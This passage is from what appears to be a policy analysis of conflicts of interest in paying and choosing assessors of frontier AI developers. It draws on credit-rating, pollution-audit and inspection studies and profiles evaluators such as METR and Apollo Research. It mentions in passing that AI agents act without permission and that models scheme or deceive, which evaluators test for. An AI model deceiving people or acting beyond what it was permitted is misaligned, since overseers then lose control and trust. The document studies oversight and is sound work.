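*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models companies that shop for favorable ratings and rating agencies that can lie. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency gets an imperfect private signal about which it is. The agency shows its rating to the company selling the investment, which pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand that the agency has a conflict of interest. If the investment fails and investors learn that the agency lied, they ignore its ratings in future.

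The agency gives a good rating regardless of its signal whenever the fee is larger than the value of the reputation it expects to lose. This is the same comparison of qR with pL, with q equal to 1 because no issuer pays for a bad rating. The model also predicts more inflated ratings for clients that are large or return often, and during booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely. Laws such as the one in Illinois forbid fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct form of this incentive, but assessors can still have a reason to favor a client that might hire them again.

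Adding a second agency can reduce the total benefit to investors and issuers, because the issuer gets another chance at a good rating. The model implies that two honest agencies produce less total benefit than one honest agency, but more than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The harm disappears if issuers have to buy a rating from both agencies, because a bad rating then earns the same fee as a good one and investors see both ratings.

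Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which all investors are rational and shopping plays no part. Nobody can see how hard an agency works, so when competition lowers fees, agencies put in less effort and ratings become less accurate. Errors also tend to be larger for new kinds of securities, which have no track record to study. Economists built both models with the 2008 financial crisis in mind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though their assumptions are quite different.

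Competition looks better in Lizzeri's (1999) *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, where it can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know about quality. Certifiers in this model never lie, but they can choose what to reveal. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

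Sellers can have reason to pay for a label even when buyers learn nothing from it. Imagine products worth anything from nothing to $100 million, evenly spread, whose true value only the seller knows. A certifier sells the same label to every seller who pays. Buyers assume that a product without the label is worthless, so every seller wants it. A labelled product sells for the average value, $50 million, and the certifier can charge each seller nearly that much. If the certifier published exact values instead, sellers of poor products would no longer pay.

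This is an extreme case, but vague certificates are common. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, note that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories give products a pass-or-fail label and typically keep exact test results confidential. They contrast the voluntary Energy Star label on American household appliances, which shows only that a product meets a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives its expected energy use and cost. A law that requires AI audits could likewise specify what the published report must contain.

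*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) adds that Lizzeri's result holds even if certifiers can be bribed, since nobody would bribe a certifier for a label that reveals nothing. The result no longer holds if producers need an incentive to invest in quality, which is the more relevant case for AI. If an auditor will find that a developer "substantially complied" with its framework whether it spends $5 million or $100 million on protecting its weights, the audit gives the developer no reason to spend the larger amount.

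Bolton and colleagues reach a different conclusion about competition than Lizzeri does because rating agencies in their model can lie and issuers can hide bad ratings, while Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule. Whether competition among AI assessors would help depends a lot on whether a law or contract fixes, before the work starts, what the assessor will publish. If the developer can see the results before deciding what is published, having more assessors mostly gives it more results to choose from.

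### If customers paid instead

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh find that credit ratings contain larger errors when the company orders them than when investors do. But investors ask for ratings too often, including when the information isn't worth its cost, so it is unclear which arrangement is better overall. Another, practical problem with having investors pay is that once one has bought a rating, others can often use it for free. If everyone waits for somebody else to pay, there may be no ratings at all. A hospital that commissioned an audit of an AI developer would face the same problem, and the developer could refuse to let the auditor in.

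Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that the market can be better informed when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do. If a seller could have bought a certificate but didn't, buyers can infer that it probably has something to hide. They can't infer anything about the product from a missing certificate when buyers are responsible for paying. Stahl and Strausz also argue that a certifier paid by buyers has a perverse incentive to obstruct transparency.

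This argument works well for voluntary assessments, provided that customers notice which developers have none. It applies less well to compulsory audits, where every developer has a report and customers have to judge how good each one is. It also doesn't address assessors that hide what they find. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) proposes a "platform-pays" alternative for credit ratings, in which an intermediary stands between the issuer and the agency. For AI, developers could pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire assessors. Free riding would then not matter, and no developer could choose its own examiner.

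### The argument from reputation

Defenders of auditee-pays reply that assessors have to protect their reputations, because developers will have no reason to buy reports that people don't believe. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) presents a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. Cole and Cooley accept that some distortion remains, because issuers need not reveal ratings they dislike.

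Cole and Cooley blame distorted ratings more on regulators' reliance on ratings than on who pays for them. When regulators allow a fund to hold only highly rated bonds, issuers need a high rating even if nobody believes it. Compulsory AI audits could have the same effect. A developer in Illinois will need a signed report to comply with the law, and the least demanding auditor that qualifies can supply one. Regulators can limit this by disqualifying bad auditors, but Illinois does not license AI auditors, so it has no licence to withdraw.

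Mathis and colleagues found that reputation is enough to discipline a rating agency only if the agency earns a large enough share of its income from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings because it can exploit the trust it has built. A specialist AI assessor earns most of its money from complex products, so by this reasoning a firm with a broader business would be safer. Such a firm may also know less about AI, however, and DeAngelo's definition of audit quality requires an assessor to be able to find problems as well as willing to report them.

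An assessor may also protect its reputation at the expense of accuracy. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliable ratings. For example, an assessor that alone calls a popular model dangerous may look foolish for years if nothing happens, even if it was right about the risk. It may therefore prefer to agree with everyone else, because if disaster follows, it can say that nobody saw it coming.

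### Few developers and rare disasters

Reputation works only if assessors expect repeat business, outsiders can see when an assessor got something wrong, and customers care enough to stop trusting that assessor.

Annual audits would provide repeat business, but the prospect of being hired again also makes an assessor reluctant to upset its client, especially when there are only a handful of developers to work for. Repeat audits can also make assessors slow to correct their mistakes. In a two-period version of Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, the contract that best rewards a careful first rating pays little after a mistake, so the rating agency puts too little effort into revising the rating. Similarly, an AI auditor that discovered an old flaw in its second year would have to admit that its first report was wrong.

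Outsiders can see some kinds of failure more easily than others. If an assessor vouches for a chatbot's filters and users get around them within days, everyone can tell that the assessment was poor. But even the developer may never notice a theft of model weights, and few outsiders see what a company does with an internal research model.

The worst disasters would be visible, but they are too rare to deter assessors from hiding flaws. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance over five years is about 5 per cent, the same as p in the original example, so an assessor looking five years ahead would stay silent. After ten years, about 90 per cent of assessors who hid such a flaw would have seen no catastrophe. Even after a catastrophe, outsiders might not learn what the assessor knew. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell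 whether a failed investment had an honest rating, and concede that this is somewhat extreme. The assumption would be even more extreme for AI assessments if reports were redacted and an accident had several possible causes.

Customers care about some of the risks an assessment covers. A bank wants to know whether a developer will leak its data, and it can switch to another developer. It has much less reason to pay for protection against an engineered pandemic, since most of the victims would not be its customers and another developer's model might cause one anyway. Insurers and governments have stronger reasons to care about catastrophic risks, but only if they would bear the losses and can read enough of the report to judge it.

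Reputation is thus likely to discipline assessors best on flaws that are common, visible and bad for customers, and worst on weight theft, internal misuse and catastrophic risks. For those, someone has to create a chance of catching poor assessments before anything goes wrong. Re-checks do this, and planted flaws could too. A regulator could arrange with a developer's board to leave a known weakness in place, such as an account with excessive access to the weights, and see whether the assessor reports it. This would give the regulator a measure of the assessor's quality within weeks.

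## What studies of paid inspectors in other fields found

Economists have tested several of these remedies on real inspectors, although not on AI assessors. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how a randomly chosen group of factories got their pollution auditors. Most other research on paid inspectors lacks this random assignment, because the researchers could only observe a market and estimate what would otherwise have happened.

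### How Gujarat's factories hired their auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the experiment normally hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

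On paper, this system had more safeguards than the Illinois AI law. The regulator certified the audit teams and had to recertify them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and the regulator could close plants that filed no report.

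The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but the visits and laboratory work for a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors who charged the lower price were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Because the regulator didn't trust the reports, it barely read them, and auditors ran little risk of losing their certification.

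### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before.

Each of the 233 plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, at the same outlets and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

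Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors didn't know that anyone would check their work. The researchers could therefore compare reports with independent measurements under both arrangements.

### The effect on false reports

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. In 73 per cent of cases, they reported a figure between three quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, 59 per cent of plants exceeded the limit and only 19 per cent fell in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors had written down a passing figure without measuring anything.

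Across all the pollutants in the comparison, the new arrangement removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | about 85% | about 56% | 29 points |
| The researchers, from a central fund | about 67% | about 62% | 5 points |

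Some audit firms worked under both the old and new arrangements at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported readings within the limit about 18 percentage points less often at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. The new arrangement paid well and might have attracted better auditors, but that would not explain a difference within the same firms. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did it more honestly when they had a financial reason to. Extra training would probably have achieved little in Gujarat, because the auditors' main problem was a lack of independence.

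Some false reporting continued with assigned auditors. In their reports, 39 per cent of the readings for suspended particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors. For one common measure of organic water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been chance.

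The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them remained above the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, which helps explain this pattern. The regulator's records show that it closed or disconnected plants, or threatened closure, in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

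The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had other evidence that those readings were genuine, so the larger estimate may well be right. Still, the evidence that auditors reported more honestly is stronger than the evidence that factories polluted less.

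They tentatively put the cost of the new arrangement at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive. The cost of cutting pollution, for instance, includes equipment but not the expense of running it.

### Why the experiment can't show which change worked

The study could not separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the new arrangement got an assigned auditor, central payment and the possibility of a re-check, and in the second year its auditor also got pay for accuracy. Separating the effects would have required groups of plants with different combinations of these changes, such as assigned auditors but no re-checks. With 473 plants, each group would have been too small to give a reliable answer.

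When pay for accuracy began in 2010, the pollution levels that assigned auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other group. The researchers take this as a sign that the bonus worked. But they also drew the auditors again at the start of that year, after showing them how accurate their earlier readings had been. An auditor who learned that the colleges had caught a false figure might have become more careful even without a bonus.

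There is also tentative evidence that re-checks help. Auditors whom plants had hired in the usual way reported more accurately after the colleges re-checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Higher pay alone would have let auditors keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Re-checks alone would have left plants free to look for lenient auditors. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would still have had a reason to invent the numbers. The argument is plausible, but it comes from economic theory and the experiment didn't test it. A legislator who adopted only random assignment could not assume that false reports would fall by four fifths.

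The experiment has other limits. It lasted two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. About 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a given year, though the main results on false reporting largely held after statistical corrections for this. The experiment does show that Gujarat's existing rules, which required auditors to be certified and limited how long they could keep a client, were not enough to prevent false reporting.

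### When Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers

Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually get a credit rating, which investors use to judge how likely the company is to repay. Rating agencies originally sold these ratings to investors. Moody's started charging the rated companies instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four years between the two changes to study what happens when the rated company pays.

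One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have affected both agencies' ratings.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. These ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. In their 2011 summary, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Few investors would have noticed an error that small on any single bond.

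Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. If so, S&P might have been too pessimistic before 1974. Paying clients also give agencies private information, which can justify a better rating for a sound company. Both papers could be right if payment made S&P better informed and also more eager to please, but then it is hard to say whether investors lost anything.

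AI assessors face a similar trade-off, since developers give the assessors they hire access that uninvited researchers don't get. But a law can require developers to give access without letting them choose the assessor, as the Gujarat arrangement did.

Credit ratings might still be biased if investors paid for them again. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that when investors paid, participants' ratings were biased towards the paying investor's interests, though less so if the rated company had sophisticated investors. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, may prefer a high rating to an accurate one. The evidence is preliminary, but it is a reason for caution about having an AI developer's customers or insurers hire the assessor.

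### When a third rating agency entered the market

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether competition makes lenient assessors stricter. They studied corporate bond ratings, a market that Moody's and S&P had long dominated. A third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could check whether the two older agencies behaved differently where they faced more competition.

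One study of credit ratings used about 1.1 million bond ratings from 1995 to 2006 to measure Fitch's share of each industry, then compared that share with the ratings from S&P and Moody's. A typical increase in competition went with a rise of one step on the rating scale for about one company in five. With controls for lasting differences between companies and for changes in their finances, this fell to about one in nine, and the result became statistically weaker.

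The older agencies' ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share of the market, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. These figures come from one version of the analysis. The loss of information matters more than the rise in ratings, because investors can allow for ratings that are all slightly too high but not for ratings that distinguish less well between safe and risky companies.

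Shopping for ratings probably doesn't explain this. S&P and Moody's rated almost every publicly sold corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't avoid a bad rating by leaving them out. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the profits the two agencies could expect from a good reputation, which gave them less reason to protect it. This also happened without fees that depended on the result, which Illinois forbids for AI auditors. S&P's published fees in 2008 rose with the size of the bond issue, up to a cap.

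Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the evidence and disagreed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed from the rest in other ways. Once they controlled for such differences, they found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this problem by predicting Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995. The dispute shows that the result depends heavily on the statistical method, so it is weak evidence about AI.

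Becker and Milbourn also cite contrary evidence from Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, whose study of insurance companies' ratings found that the arrival of a second agency improved the ratings. Moving from one assessor to two may help even if moving from two to three does harm. Frontier AI has only a few assessors for each kind of risk, so the insurance case may be the closer comparison.

### New York's vehicle emissions tests

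There is much more evidence on competition from vehicle inspections. In New York State, drivers choose a private garage to test their vehicle's emissions, and the garage decides whether the vehicle passes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed, so they had more business to lose by testing honestly. New garages seemed to be lenient to attract customers. Because the state restricted prices, garages couldn't compete by offering a cheaper test and had more reason to offer an easier one. A law that fixed AI auditors' fees but let developers choose their auditor could have the same effect.

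The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates and did not watch the tests. Drivers in areas with many garages may have looked after their vehicles better, and statistical controls can't entirely rule that out. But differences in maintenance wouldn't easily explain why garages lost more customers after failing their cars when a competitor was nearby.

An inspector can be lenient without forging a result. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, describe inspectors who retest a borderline vehicle until it passes, as well as outright fraud such as testing a cleaner car in its place. An AI assessor could similarly rerun a borderline safety test with slightly different settings and report the most reassuring result. Every number in the report would be genuine, so a regulator would need the records of all the test runs to catch this.

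### Websites with a seal of trust

When certification is voluntary, the companies that seek it may differ from those that don't. The American company TRUSTe sold websites a seal that vouched for how they handled personal information. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

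Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 500,000 popular websites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for dangers such as spam and harmful downloads. According to *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, his summary of an early version of the study, 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. The difference remained after he adjusted for the sites' popularity and, roughly, for their type.

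The seal probably attracted dubious websites rather than making websites worse. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a well-known bank that customers already trust, so it has more reason to apply, and it will get the seal if the certifier checks too little. Edelman found better results for BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, so the problem seems to be weak checking rather than certification itself.

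TRUSTe (2006) disputed the early findings, saying that 12 per cent of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it checked the right things. A stronger objection would have been that TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor looked mainly at other dangers. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. In 2014, however, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that in more than 1,000 cases TRUSTe had skipped the annual recertification it promised, which makes Edelman's account of its checking more credible.

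The result has limited relevance to frontier AI developers, since there are too few of them for a dubious one to go unnoticed. It is more relevant to the many smaller companies that sell products built on their models and might buy an AI safety certificate to reassure customers.

### Governments that inspect the auditors

Financial auditors in the United States still work for the companies they audit, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has examined a selection of each audit firm's work. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, including foreign firms, but some foreign governments have refused to allow its inspections.

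Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups before inspections began, and the later difference appeared even in countries that had their own audit regulator.

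Governments were not randomly assigned to admit foreign inspectors, so those that admitted them may differ from those that refused. A lasting difference between the countries would probably have shown up before inspections began, but a reform that some of them introduced at about the same time as inspections would not have.

Another difficulty is that nobody can observe audit quality directly. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared public signs of a good audit with what PCAOB inspectors found, and several matched. But auditors who warned that a client might fail were more likely to have done deficient work, perhaps because they used the warning as a disclaimer. Lamoreaux's measure based on these warnings may therefore be misleading, though his other two measures don't depend on them.

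DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, provide firmer evidence on audits of companies' financial controls. When inspectors found more deficiencies in these audits, the auditors later issued more adverse opinions, and they issued them to clients that deserved them rather than to clients in general. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors did more work.

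Inspections seem to have improved financial auditing while companies continued to choose and pay their auditors, which is encouraging for governments that don't want to choose AI assessors themselves. However, the PCAOB can penalise audit firms, and the work it inspects follows detailed standards. Illinois has no such inspector for AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would create one for licensed assessors, but not for the annual auditors of smaller developers.

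### An audit law for hiring algorithms

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. It may choose and pay the auditor, provided the auditor has no other financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor and did not help develop the tool.

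The core of the audit is the "impact ratio". If a tool selects 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although somebody who wants to sue the employer might use that ratio as evidence.

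In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, since many may have used no such tool. Under the city's rules, an employer is also exempt if a person makes the decision and the tool's score doesn't outweigh the other factors or override that person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this exemption, and they don't have to explain their reasoning to anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt, mistaken or hiding something.

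Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Hiring tools may be that fair, but employers with bad results may also have left them unpublished because they decided the law didn't apply to them or accepted the risk of a fine. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, much less than a discrimination lawsuit would cost.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, as might be expected when rejected applicants rarely know whether software was involved. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three quarters of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place.

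The department had also examined 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had no reason to please the employers, so this was probably a failure of skill or effort. Government assessors can also miss things, and only the second check revealed how much this department had missed.

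Frontier AI laws will probably avoid some of these problems. It is widely known roughly which developers the Illinois law covers, so if one of them publishes no audit summary, the attorney general can start by investigating that developer. The EU Code's exemption for models that a developer considers as safe as an earlier one is more like employers' freedom to exempt themselves.

### How far the results apply to AI

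The remedies in Gujarat depended on a measurement that two people could repeat. The auditor and the engineering college sampled the same chimney with the same equipment, and the law set a limit in milligrams. An auditor whose readings repeatedly differed widely from the college's was careless or dishonest. No comparable measurement shows that a frontier model is safe, and a regulator that paid assessors for agreeing with each other might only lead them to run the same tests.

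Many of the checks in an audit of an AI developer are easier to repeat. A second auditor can count how many employees could copy the model weights in March, or find out whether a model was released before its safety tests had finished. The auditor can also rerun a test if the developer has kept the exact version of the model. Re-checks and pay for accuracy could probably work for these parts of an audit much as they did in Gujarat. They would work less well for the overall judgement of whether a model's risk is acceptable, which licensed assessors would make under the FRONTIER Act.

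The small number of AI developers also makes lax assessors harder to identify. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, dozens of audit firms and several pollutants to measure at each plant, so a lax auditor soon built up a record. With six AI developers, re-checking about a fifth of the audits would mean only one re-check a year. Suppose that one assessor in four is lax, and that a re-check contradicts a lax assessor half the time and, because the tests are unreliable, an honest one a fifth of the time. After a single contradiction, the chance that the assessor is lax is only about 45 per cent, and few regulators would withdraw a licence on that basis. They would do better to re-check every audit at first, or to re-check many separate findings within each audit.

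Random assignment also has less effect when there are few assessors. If four firms are qualified, the firm that examined a developer this year has a one in four chance of examining it again next year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it is expensive to learn how a client works. This would suit AI assessments, although it would give the assessor and the developer's staff more time to become friendly.

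They also point out that assessors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that American experience shows this isn't enough without supervision. AI assessors may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. Many of them chose the work because they worry about the technology, and being caught inventing test results would end their careers. A reform like Gujarat's, which removed four fifths of the false reports there, would then have fewer to remove. The pressure on an AI assessor is more likely to affect which tests it runs, how long it persists and how it words a doubtful result. None of the studies of other industries measured how much assigning the assessor would change those choices.

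## Who assesses frontier developers and who pays them

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, takes no fees from developers, but its staff have described facing this kind of pressure. In early 2026 they examined what AI agents could do without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected some of the staff's decisions. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and they tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

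A careful assessor would leave out a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because customers choosing between developers would want them. METR also let companies withdraw silently before they had approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing the likely findings.

### How the assessors earn their money

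METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but that it uses large amounts of free model access from them for evaluations, research and engineering. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to such donations if the employees were not senior decision-makers and the money made up less than half of its funding.

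Some indirect ties remain. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn has also called for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it is hard to guess which findings he would prefer. METR also advises the AI Office, which plans to score assessors on their independence. METR helped develop the idea behind the developers' safety frameworks, so it is partly judging its own idea when it assesses how well a framework works.

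Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception in models, began as a non-profit project. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records one grant of $2,178,700. In January 2026 the project became a public benefit corporation, a company that can have shareholders but whose directors must also consider a stated public mission. It raised money from investors and set up a separate product arm, which started with software for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo is offering the software first to companies that lead in developing or using agents, so a developer could buy it while Apollo is evaluating that developer's models. In the announcement, Apollo didn't disclose how much it earns from developers.

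To protect its mission, Apollo Research reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders, but the other two directors can outvote that person. In an earlier account of its work, Apollo said it had advised an AI developer on the part of the developer's safety policy that covered deceptive models. If the developer later hired Apollo to assess that policy, Apollo would be checking its own advice.

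Irregular, the commercial firm that tests models' hacking abilities, has the clearest commercial interest. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding, led by Sequoia and Redpoint, and millions in annual revenue. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it to test their models and recommend ways to prevent misuse. Irregular also designs defences, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* credits it with creating compliance standards and roadmaps for customers. A firm that sells a developer both a security plan and the test of that plan has a reason to find that the plan works, although people who build defences often know best where those defences fail.

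The UK AI Security Institute takes no money from developers. Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, which makes it much larger than METR or Apollo. It has also donated to METR and hired Apollo to write tests for deception. But the institute is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain and that signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

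Large professional firms depend less on any one developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) named the consulting company Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Anthropic says an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year and could easily afford to lose Anthropic's fees. However, in December 2025 it announced that it would train about 30,000 staff to use Anthropic's Claude models and sell services based on them, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

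| Assessor | Legal form | Money from developers | What else it supplies | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | No fees, but free model access | Incident investigations | METR, though developers can usually redact |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Amount undisclosed | Agent-monitoring software | OpenAI reviewed its report on the o1 model |
| Irregular | Investor-backed company | Yes | Defences and compliance plans | OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5 |
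| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | No | Tests and research, free of charge | Terms mostly unpublished |
| Schellman | Private assessment firm | Clients pay | Security and privacy assessments | Usually the client |

### What OpenAI's contracts let an assessor publish

Brundage and colleagues note that developers and assessors normally keep their contracts confidential, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its own in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. The Illinois law will similarly ban auditors' fees that depend on results.

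The rules on publication give OpenAI much more influence. Under one excerpt, an assessor must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidential information and factual errors. This is reasonable, since an assessor can misunderstand a test or reveal how to get around a safeguard. But the published excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds or set a deadline for its answer.

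Suppose an assessor tests an early version of a model in May, with its safeguards switched off, and finds that it can plan a serious cyberattack. In June OpenAI releases a later version with safeguards. The contract treats unreleased versions as non-public, so the May results remain confidential after the launch. Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from the released version, but if they repeat the test on it, the safeguards may hide the ability found in May.

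The excerpts also class the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor might be unable to tell readers that OpenAI had refused to let it publish something. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

METR has since negotiated better terms. Earlier agreements required it to submit some reports for a company's approval, but the four companies in its spring 2026 exercise had no right to approve the public report. In October six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with access much like that of the company's staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes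 that it can still require some redactions.

Anthropic used a similar right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. The report contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is considerably better than a veto because readers know that evidence is missing, though they still have to trust METR about what it contained.

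### How OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath came out late

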